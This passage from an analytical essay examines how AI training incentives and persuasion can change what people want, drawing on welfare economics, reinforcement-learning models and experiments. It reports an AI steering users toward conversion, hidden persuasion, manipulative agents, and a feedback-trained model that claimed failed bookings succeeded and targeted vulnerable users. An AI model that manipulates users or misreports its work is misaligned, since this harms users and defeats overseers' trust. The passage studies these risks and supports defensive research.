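Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may still be no definite answer to which is better overall. If there isn't, he violates no principle of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. Correcting Joe's errors therefore may not make his choices consistent. Infante and colleagues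 accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are complicated.

They regard Bernheim and Rangel's method as similar to purification, because it discards choices made with impaired reasoning and relies on whatever is consistent in the rest. This criticism seems too harsh on the basic rule, which allows Alice's salad and burger to remain unranked. It is stronger against excluding choices, particularly if an analyst does so in order to get a ranking.

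Experiments on elicitation also support the critics. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. If people consulted a stored ranking, they should favor the same bet both times. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, quotes their conclusion that people often construct preferences "in the process of elicitation". Eliciting a choice can also have lasting effects. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

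Hausman replied that we can often purify preferences without assuming an inner agent. He described someone who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her, and regrets each one immediately. He argued that she would surely prefer fruit if she were fully rational. He may be right, but her regret is part of the evidence for that conclusion, and the assistant's soothing removed Alice's regret.

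*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently. It takes purified preferences to be those a person would have if their attitudes were consistent with one another, whatever their mental processes. This avoids the doubtful psychology but does not pick out a single answer, because we could make the mug prices consistent by raising one, lowering the other, or setting both somewhere in between.

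Bernheim's own reply concedes much more. He now calls "true preferences" fictions and thinks that people weigh up the many sides of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question. But he thinks they can still make mistakes about how options lead to outcomes. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box because she remembers bananas in it, but it contains pears, and the red box has apples. She is wrong only about what the boxes contain. Bernheim thinks an analyst should overrule a choice only if the person misunderstood the options given the available information, and would otherwise have chosen differently. Where well-informed choices still conflict, the analyst should report a range. If someone would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put, it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to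 them.

Thoma (2021) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that this version survives the criticism. Hidden consistent preferences are psychologically implausible if they are supposed to be real mental states, and if they are merely what people would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what those people care about now. Thoma avoids both problems by starting from desires about features of the options, such as health, taste and cost. Those desires may be too imprecise to settle every trade-off, so we should expect an incomplete ranking.

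Thoma and Bernheim answer the objection about the inner agent, but manipulation raises a different problem. Both take a person's basic desires as the starting point and look for errors in the reasoning that follows. They would find the error if the assistant lied to Alice about her test results, but not if it changed how much she cares about her health, because then it would have changed the desires they start from rather than her reasoning.

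Sugden maintains the criticism in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* and argues that opportunity comes before welfare. His criterion, as Thoma describes it, counts people as better off when they gain options without losing any. Economists who use it don't have to rank salads and burgers. But it also gives them no reason to object to the soothing of Alice, because the soothing removes none of her options.

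### Attention to reasons, and preferences that people choose

*Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, gives a more detailed account of how preferences change. In their model, a person has a fixed ranking of bundles of properties, and her preferences between options depend on which of their properties motivate her at the time. Suppose Alice ranks "healthy" above "tasty", and "tasty" above having neither property. When both properties motivate her, she prefers the salad, which is healthy, to the burger, which is tasty. If the soothing stops health from motivating her, the salad has no property that motivates her, so she prefers the burger, even though her ranking of the bundles hasn't changed.

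This gives economists a way to describe a change of preference without denying it or treating it as inexplicable. It also lets us ask more specifically which properties an AI made its user notice or ignore. But Dietrich and List set out to explain preferences, and this kind of model does not tell us which properties ought to motivate Alice. An assistant could produce the same switch by hiding the health risks or by freeing her from an exaggerated fear of them.

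People sometimes also take part in choosing what to care about. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When deciding whether to adopt a new one, they give some weight to how their future looks from their current worldview and some to how it would look from the new one. The trait that sets this balance is "mindset flexibility". In the Bernheim and colleagues formula, a person with worldview α chooses the worldview α′ that maximises

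(1 − λ)·U(α′, z(α′)) + λ·U(α, z(α′))

where z(α′) is what they would do after adopting α′, and λ is the weight on the worldview they have now.

In the jazz example, Alice's week scores 11 if she keeps her old tastes. If she takes up the new ones, she will listen for four hours, which scores 14 by the new tastes and 10 by the old, so the formula gives 14 − 4λ. She will choose to become a jazz lover if λ is below three quarters. Bernheim and colleagues also analyse a case with two possible actions and worldviews that can lie anywhere between two extremes. In that case, people move all the way to one extreme or the other, depending on which side of a threshold they start. If an AI nudged someone just across the threshold, they could then move to the other extreme without further influence.

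Like the heroin model, the calculation assumes that scores under the old and new tastes can be compared on one scale. But someone who knowingly takes up a new outlook gives at least some evidence of how the two compare, while Alice and the person in the heroin model gave none.

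## How training gives an AI reason to change what people want

An AI can have reason to change someone's preferences even if nobody designed it to. Developers usually train a system with a score that depends on how people react, through clicks, ratings or comparisons between answers. Those reactions depend on people's state of mind, and if the system can raise its score by changing that state of mind, training will tend to favour doing so. People choosing a new outlook for themselves can judge it by their current standards as well as the new ones, but a training score may give their current standards very little weight.

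### A separate reward function for each state of mind

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

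Carroll and colleagues extend this to people who change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could be in
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a reward function for each cognitive state θ

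Each reward function can score any step, including steps when the person is in a different state of mind. This lets the model represent someone who, while sober, has firm views about what should happen when they are drunk.

A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. One example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step the AI either shows him conspiracy content, which puts him in an "influenced" state, or does nothing, which returns him to his "natural" one. Natural Bob rates being shown the content at −100 and being left alone at 10, while influenced Bob rates them at 100 and −100. Natural Bob wants the AI to leave him alone even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob wants to be shown the content even if he later recovers. No policy is best for both, so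 the designer has to choose how to combine their ratings.

### Real-time, final and myopic reward

Real-time reward scores each step by what the person thinks at that step. The AI loses 100 points for the first exposure, because Bob is still in his natural state, but gains 100 for each later exposure.

| Horizon (steps) | Total if the AI leaves Bob alone | Total if the AI shows him conspiracies at every step |
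|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the AI does better by converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because natural Bob's objection counts only once, however long he then remains one.

A defender of real-time reward could say that if these numbers are right, converting Bob is best for him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires adding up well-being over time and putting the ratings of two different selves on one scale, and philosophers dispute both. Letting natural Bob object more strongly when the horizon is longer doesn't help much. Rating the first exposure at −1,000 would protect him over ten steps, but influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the two could keep responding to each other indefinitely.

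Maximising real-time reward can even give an AI reason to influence a person who opposes the influence in every state of mind. In another of their examples, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and rates them at 25 and 20 afterwards. The person prefers inaction in both states, and ten steps of it would earn the AI 50 points. But the AI earns 185 if it influences the person at every step except the last, because the influenced person rates both actions higher.

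They also imagine a robot that plays the cooking game Overcooked with a person who enjoys delivering plates but not onions. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a person who enjoyed delivering onions would have more deliveries to enjoy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the person's taste for delivering onions starts at 0, and each onion they deliver moves it halfway to 1, so three onions raise it to 0.875. The robot therefore has reason to block the plates until the person gives up and delivers onions.

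Final reward scores every step by what the person thinks at the end, so Bob's original objection does not count. The rule would lead the AI to convert him even with a horizon of one step, because he rates the exposure at 100 once it has changed him, while leaving him alone earns only 10. Supporters of the rule can argue that people often understand an experience better in retrospect.

Myopic reward counts only the next step, scored by what the person thinks now. This protects natural Bob, but if the AI meets Bob after someone else has converted him, it will keep showing him conspiracies. Myopic reward can also favour influence that increases reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues also examine rules based on the person's initial ratings, the ratings they would have had without the AI, or agreement among all their possible selves.

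### Where real training methods fit

| Rule | Training methods that resemble it |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks; chatbots that learn from a user's rating of every message and maximise the total over a conversation |
| Final reward | Chatbots that learn from one rating of a whole conversation; standard training from human feedback, if each word or word fragment counts as a step |
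| Myopic reward | Most recommenders in use when Carroll and colleagues wrote; standard training from human feedback, if each full answer counts as a step |

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers people are likely to prefer. RLHF appears twice in the table because its classification depends on what counts as a step. Annotators judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can do well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information. But training usually rewards the model for one answer at a time, so it doesn't directly reward the effect of that answer on the rest of the conversation.

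These resemblances are only approximate. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system can detect people's states of mind from what it observes, that different people change in similar ways, and that training covers a wide enough range of cases. Without these assumptions, the learned reward probably mixes different people in different moods, which they don't expect to be any safer. Annotators also often rate conversations they did not take part in. This gives the model a direct reason to influence the annotators, which may not carry over to users.

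More recent assessments mostly agree about the incentive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that RLHF "may reward models for manipulating users", but notes limited evidence on how large the effects of more manipulative systems will be. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, focuses on preference labels collected within a single session, which favour answers that make people feel better straight away, often by agreeing with them. Companies' wish to retain users also encourages such answers. The paper cites a widely reported case in which a late-night chat turned into days of continuous engagement, with the assistant repeatedly reinforcing the user's sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. One case can't show that the training caused this, but labels collected message by message would be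 unlikely to capture harm that builds up over days.

### Longer and shorter horizons

If an AI converts Bob because it looks three steps ahead, an obvious remedy is to shorten its planning horizon. A theorem by Carroll and colleagues gives some support for this in cases with two cognitive states, no randomness, and influence that the person can't undo. If the AI could, in the long run, earn more reward per step after influencing the person than it ever could without doing so, then with a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence the person.

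Training can favor influencing people because the AI loses reward once and gains reward at every later step. If influencing someone loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step, the AI comes out ahead after a little more than 1,000 steps. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the AI stops, but the arithmetic is similar. The theorem doesn't discount later rewards, so it may not apply to a system that gives much less weight to rewards in the distant future. It also doesn't show that a real system would discover this strategy during training.

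A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system trained on five-step episodes can't carry out a ten-step plan. But a longer horizon can weaken the incentive for some kinds of influence, because the total reward then includes later losses.

A longer horizon can discourage some forms of influence, such as clickbait. A misleading headline gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers engagement later. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait for any user who still trusts it. One with a long enough horizon does better by serving proper news until the final step, then switching to clickbait because it has no future trust to lose. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, they warn that longer horizons could also let a recommender learn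 to encourage addictive use, which takes more than one step.

Either lengthening or shortening the horizon may give the system a reason to influence people. In one constructed example, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative. Influence is the better policy only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested the system at 5 steps and again at 20 would miss the problem.

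It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, but it based each choice on a prediction of how long the user would keep watching during the session. Carroll and colleagues describe what happens when developers repeatedly retrain such a system. Each version picks the videos it predicts will keep the user watching longest, the developers collect data on how users respond, and the next version learns to predict viewing time when videos are chosen that way. If the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable, this process converges on the same policy as reinforcement learning over the full session. Real recommenders don't meet these conditions exactly, so how close they get to that policy is an empirical question.

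*MONA* (2025) gives a more careful version of the myopic approach, in which the AI optimises each step separately but part of its reward is an overseer's approval of that step. The paper proves that an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. This removes the motive for plans like converting Bob now to collect his approval later, but the AI still has a motive to win the current approval by influencing whoever gives it. *MONA* also defines incentives more narrowly than Carroll and colleagues do. Its theorem concerns influence that helps the AI earn its reward, while they count an incentive whenever every optimal policy changes how the person develops compared with inaction, even if the change is a side effect.

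*Long-term Measurements* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It objects that current reinforcement learning for language models considers only immediate preferences and ignores how preferences may degrade over time. It proposes tracking users for longer, including signs that they are losing skills, and using the results to limit the model or as part of its reward. This could catch harm like that in the late-night chat. But rewarding a model based on these measurements would also give it a reason to influence what they measure, so using them as limits looks safer to me.

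### Producing the approval that counts as success

Armstrong's example of a window shows how an AI can create the approval by which people later judge it. An AI shares a room with a person and assumes that the person's behaviour reveals their true reward function. The window is shut, and the person mildly prefers it that way. The AI can make one of four suggestions:

| Suggestion | What the person then wants | Value to the person |
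|---|---|---|
| Keep the window shut | Window shut | 2 |
| Open the window | Window shut, as before | 1 if they open it anyway |
| Watch a video about mountain climbing | Window open, for the fresh air | 4 |
| Look up the local pollution | Window shut, out of an irrational fright | 3 |

The AI suggests the video because 4 is the highest value available. It needs only reasonable estimates of these values. The person opens the window and is happy with the result. If the AI had suggested looking up the pollution, the person would have been happy with a shut window instead. So we can't tell from the person's approval afterwards which state of the window was right, because the AI could have obtained approval for either.

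The AI can treat the value of an open window before any video as the true one, and any change after it as manipulation, only if it already knows that the two open windows are the same outcome. It doesn't know this, because the world after the video differs from the world without it in many small ways, and the AI is still learning which differences matter. If it assumes that people never make mistakes, as the AI in the heroin model does, it will conclude that an open window after the video really is worth 4.

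*RLHS* (2025) proposes a partial remedy for chatbots that give advice. It argues that users often rate a chatbot before they know how its advice turned out, so the chatbot can score well by making them too optimistic. The proposed method simulates the outcome of the advice and shows it to the evaluator, who may be a person or another language model, before asking for a rating. This should help when a chatbot has misled someone about the consequences. It would not help with the window, because the person still likes the fresh air afterwards, or with Alice, because she ends up content with her burgers.

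### Knowing people's values and knowing their biases

Gorman and Armstrong built a simulated video recommender to test whether it matters what information a system has about its users at the start. Every day, the recommender picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user and earns a point if the user finishes it. One version starts with no information about the user, one with their preferences, one with their irrationalities, and one with both. A fifth version also starts with the user's preferences but picks the video that fits them best, even if the user is unlikely to finish it. Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users.

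The version that starts with no knowledge gets users to finish fewer than 40 per cent of its videos at first, then improves as it learns. Knowing users' preferences and knowing their irrationalities help equally in getting them to finish videos, because the model treats the two symmetrically. But the two kinds of knowledge affect users differently. A user gains 10 − 100Δ_R² from a finished video, where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, so watching is worth the user's time only if Δ_R² is below 0.1.

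All four versions that maximise viewing leave users worse off than if they had done something else. The version given users' preferences does the least harm at first, because it can win their attention only by offering things they like. As it learns their irrationalities, it starts to exploit them and does more harm. The version given users' irrationalities exploits them as much as possible from the start, then becomes less harmful as it learns what users enjoy. Both approach the result of the version that had full information from the start.

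Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that AIs should learn values directly. Their simulation supports this for the early period. In the long run, though, what the AI knows at the start makes no difference. The outcome depends almost entirely on its objective, since the only version that benefits users is the one that isn't trying to maximise viewing. The simulated users' tastes never change, so the study covers exploiting people as they are and doesn't show that a recommender would make them more exploitable.

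*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the same trade-off more pressing. It favours models that learn individual preferences, but accepts that a model which understands someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could use them to manipulate that person. It also describes "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes.

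### Influence without a reward for it

An assistant may also change what people want by acting on an outdated model of their values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a model M of its user's values V and moves M a fraction λ of the way towards V at every step. The user learns from an environment in which the most suitable values E keep changing, and also picks up values from neighbours and through random exploration. The assistant pulls the user's values towards M by α(M − V), where α is the strength of its influence.

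If we leave out the neighbours and the random exploration, and let E move at a steady speed v, these rules imply that the user eventually trails behind E by

(v/w)·(1 + α/λ)

where w is how quickly the user learns from the environment. Without the assistant's influence, the lag is v/w. With α at 0.3 and λ at 0.1, it is four times as large. The assistant has no goal of holding the user back, but its model reflects who the user used to be, and the user partly follows it.

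Tomašev and colleagues call the resulting danger value lock-in and suggest that assistants should adapt their alignment over time. They also describe "trust traps", which arise because users in the model rely on an assistant more when it agrees with them. The user and assistant can then stay close together while both lose touch with the world around them. The model assumes the pull towards M and does not test whether real assistants exert it. It also measures success by how well people's values fit their surroundings, though they acknowledge that a good fit is not always morally right.

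Kanwal and Tran argue that any system that structures people's interactions will shape their preferences, so designers should try to govern the changes instead of pretending to avoid them. They want preferences to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. A designer could build these aims into a training objective, but would first have to decide whose reflection counts. The AI may also have already influenced the person doing the reflecting.

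## What experiments show about AI's effect on choices, opinions and preferences

An AI can change what a person chooses in the moment, the opinions they state, or what they want in the long term. Alice may order one burger, tell a survey that burgers are healthier than people claim, or still want burgers a year after she stops using the AI. Only the third is a lasting change in her preferences, and researchers have measured it least.

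### Stated opinions

The most realistic persuasion experiment so far found a very small effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave a general-purpose chatbot to 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly split them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. Another got a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The last group kept the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

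Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which is barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation with open persuasion moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned. But rarity doesn't explain the whole gap. Being in that group raised a person's chance of seeing at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points, so dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 on the people the arguments reached, still far below 0.36. A passing remark probably persuades less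 than a sustained argument. People who received the hidden arguments were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, so a company that trained a model to persuade might do better. On the other hand, they chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to move, and they paid people to keep chatting.

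Experiments that guarantee a persuasive conversation find much larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI. Compared with that group, AI persuaders moved opinions by about 14 points in the first two experiments, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8 and ordinary people by 5.

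The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and participants were very poor at noticing false ones. We therefore can't assume that people's opinions are better informed after the conversation than before it.

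The share of the effect that lasted varied widely between studies, and in the longest follow-up most of the effect had faded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also covers political opinions in the UK. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) uses a sample of about 50 people to compare a chatbot that pushed their moral judgements in a chosen direction with a neutral one. The social media row comes from a side test by Velez and colleagues, in which nearly 3,000 participants discussed social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view.

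| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements, small sample | 2 weeks | About 120% |
| Opinion of social media | 3 weeks | 60% (0.10 of 0.17 standard deviations) |
| Political opinions, *Levers* | 1 month | 36–42% |
| UK policy opinions, AI persuaders | 5–10 months | 14% (1.9 of 12.9 points) |
| UK policy opinions, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5% (0.4 of 7.3 points, no longer detectable) |

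The studies differ in topic and method, so these rows don't form a single decay curve. The first result is also fragile, because the two-week difference only just reached statistical significance after the researchers removed two outliers. Despite its title, that study measured moral judgements, which are closer to opinions than to wants. According to *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations that ran over four weeks, many studies still measure opinions only immediately after a single exposure.

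AI writing assistants can shift users' opinions without appearing to persuade them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reviews experiments in which people wrote with a language model that favoured one side of a debate. Both their text and the attitudes they reported afterwards leaned towards that side. Most of them were unaware of the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. Suggestions from an interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. One possible explanation is that people partly infer what they believe from what they have just written.

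Social media feeds can change behaviour without a matching change in opinion. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a random sample of Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms than users who kept the algorithmic feed, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In 2024, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days. Increasing or reducing the amount of hostile partisan content people saw changed their feelings about the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

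### Choices made in the moment

An AI can greatly change what a person chooses without changing what they ultimately want. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), in which people chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees. Suppose Alice invests 100 a month. One fund takes 1 from each payment and 5 per cent of the total at the end, which leaves 99 × 0.95 = 94.05 of each payment before any growth. The other takes 4 from each payment and 1 per cent of the total at the end, which leaves 96 × 0.99 = 95.04. The index multiplies both amounts equally, so the second fund leaves her with more whatever the market does.

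Anyone who wants more money should therefore want the better fund, whatever their attitude to risk. People whose chatbot promoted the better fund chose it 23.6 percentage points more often than people who got no advice, and people whose chatbot promoted the worse fund chose the better one 29.3 points less often. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with a stake in the decision made no detectable difference. Paid human advisers without financial training influenced choices in the same way, but less strongly.

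Hackenburg and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 2,888 people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI fundraiser, a professional human fundraiser, or an AI that discussed something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI fundraiser raised the average gift by 21 pence and the professionals raised it by 7 pence. When people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI fundraiser nor the professionals had a detectable effect, so there is no sign that the AI left people wanting to give more.

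In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to rate four options, talk to an AI agent, and rate the options again. A neutral agent tried to help, while two manipulative agents secretly tried to steer people towards a particular harmful option. One of the manipulative agents also had a list of psychological tactics. In emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a friend, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases with either manipulative agent and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. In financial scenarios, they switched in about 60 per cent of cases with the manipulative agents. The paper reports both 28.3 and 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent in financial scenarios, but the gap is large with either figure.

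The list of tactics made little difference to how often people switched, so a hidden goal was enough to make them switch. More than three quarters of participants found the manipulative agents helpful. However, participants answered for a fictional user whose needs the researchers had written, with no real consequences and no follow-up. Their ratings reflect what they thought this user should do, so they provide very little evidence of what participants wanted for themselves.

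*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October 2026, tests a defence against agents like these. All 488 participants asked a manipulative agent for advice. For 238 of them, the interface labelled the agent's tactics, starting after its third reply, and explained what the agent might be trying to achieve. Participants rated how true a statement was from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those who saw the labels moved 3.3 points towards the agent's goal, and the others moved 15.3.

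The labels changed participants' beliefs, but the researchers did not measure what participants wanted or follow up with them after the session. Confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points in both groups, so confidence is a poor sign that a belief is free of manipulation. The labels came from the agent's own record of its plans. When the researchers asked a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly matched those of human annotators, so this interface could not yet be used with an uncooperative system.

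### What a control group can tell us

A randomised control group estimates how people would have behaved, on average, under the comparison condition. Each person in the manipulation experiment has two possible outcomes, Y₁ with the manipulative agent and Y₀ with the neutral one, but we observe only one of them. Because chance decides who gets which agent, the two groups are alike on average, so the average Y₀ in the neutral group is a good estimate of the average Y₀ for everybody.

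In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the simpler manipulative agent and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. If we ignore sampling error, the manipulative agent must have made the difference in at least 29.5 per cent of cases. It could have made the difference in all 42.3 per cent, if none of the people who switched would have done so with the neutral agent. So between about 70 and 100 per cent of the people who switched with the manipulative agent did so because of it, but the experiment can't show whether any particular person did.

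A small average effect can result from few or many people changing their minds. A net change of 1 percentage point could mean that one person in a hundred changed their vote, or that 20 in a hundred moved one way and 19 the other. Researchers can estimate separate averages for smaller groups, such as older people or heavy users, but opposite changes within each group can still cancel out.

A human policy describes what one person would do in every situation, while a control group shows a population's average behaviour in one situation. Alice's assistant could reasonably guess what she would have ordered without its reassurance by looking at the orders of similar people who never got any, but Alice may differ from them in a way that affects what she orders.

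The comparison condition also matters because it is often another AI. Velez and colleagues compared their hidden persuader with an ordinary chatbot, and Sabour and colleagues used a neutral agent, which may have influenced people too. These experiments estimate what people would do with a different AI, which may not be what they would do without one. Both groups in the disclosure experiment faced manipulation, so it doesn't show how far people's beliefs would have moved with an honest agent. Of the experiments on choices, only the one with the two funds had a group that decided without an adviser.

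### Lasting changes in what people want

The studies that come closest to measuring what people want are about AI itself. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI. In two of their experiments, they then randomly assigned people to a five-minute conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in the future, even if they had first chosen a human. The fact that someone later chooses the AI is therefore weak evidence that its support was better for them.

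Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people had daily five-minute conversations with an AI about personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Their preferences about whom to talk to shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Most experiments don't measure a change in preference over a month of use. The shift could still come from a change in belief. Someone who learns that an AI is more understanding than they expected may choose it more often while still wanting the same thing, to feel understood.

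An AI's manner can also affect what people want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares AIs that researchers had adjusted internally to seek or avoid a relationship with the user. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions reported intentions to seek AI companionship in future that were about 6 percentage points stronger. The effect was strongest when the AI sought a relationship only moderately, so testing only the extremes could miss it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after participants completed 12 sessions over three weeks. If that finding holds up, flattering AI can make people want human company less by making it feel worse in comparison.

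An intention stated on a questionnaire is not yet a lasting want, and neither is a change in someone's current priorities, as Rahman and colleagues found with 200 American adults. Participants read about someone's dilemma, wrote advice, and filled in a standard values questionnaire. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The others read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had written.

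The people who had a conversation put more weight on personal interests and less on social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with those who read the list. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. The conversation probably brought some values to mind for a few minutes rather than changing people's values, though the researchers might have reported such a change if they had stopped after the conversation. The brief effect could still matter to someone making a big decision at the time.

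There is good evidence that AI can change people's choices and opinions, and some evidence that it can change how much they want AI company. I would not conclude that deeper preferences are safe from AI's influence, because hardly anyone has tracked them for long enough. All of these experiments were far shorter than Alice's year of reassurance.

### What models learn from users' approval

Most of these experiments used systems designed to persuade. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval would by itself produce similar behaviour. The researchers took a small language model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They compared the result with the same model before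 this training.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. As a booking assistant, the model learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error. As an adviser, it learned to leave out the dangers of things like smoking. Simulated users there who took the harmful action enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model raised its score by changing what users did, much as Armstrong's AI does with the window.

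Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users in a therapy setting responsive to harmful validation. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their destructive habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A model can therefore do great harm to one user in fifty while hardly changing the averages. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change.

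Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but began talking users out of travelling.

No real people took part, so the study can't show how many users would reward such behaviour. It does show that training can produce the behaviour if a few users reward it, even when conversations last only one or two steps. Velez and colleagues provide limited related evidence. They used a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will like, to score replies to the same messages. The subtly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. If a developer rewarded persuasion as well as approval, training might therefore favour persuasion that users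 find harder to notice.

### Changing how people express a preference

Influence can also make someone's answers better evidence of what they want. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people state their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Algorithms that learn from comparisons have to assume some rule by which people make them. A common assumption is

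P(person prefers clip 1 to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score₁ − score₂))

but there are several ways to score a clip. One adds up the reward collected during the clip. Another measures regret, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best ones available.

Judging by points collected and judging by regret can give opposite answers. In the researchers' driving game, each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. In one clip, the car makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin each time, for a total of 0. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −3. Someone who judges by points collected will prefer the first clip about 95 per cent of the time. But the detour leaves the car 13 moves from the goal, so the best possible final score is now 37 instead of 40. Someone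 who judges by regret will prefer the second clip about 95 per cent of the time. Both people want the same thing, but an algorithm that assumes they judge by the same rule will draw the wrong conclusion about what one of them wants.

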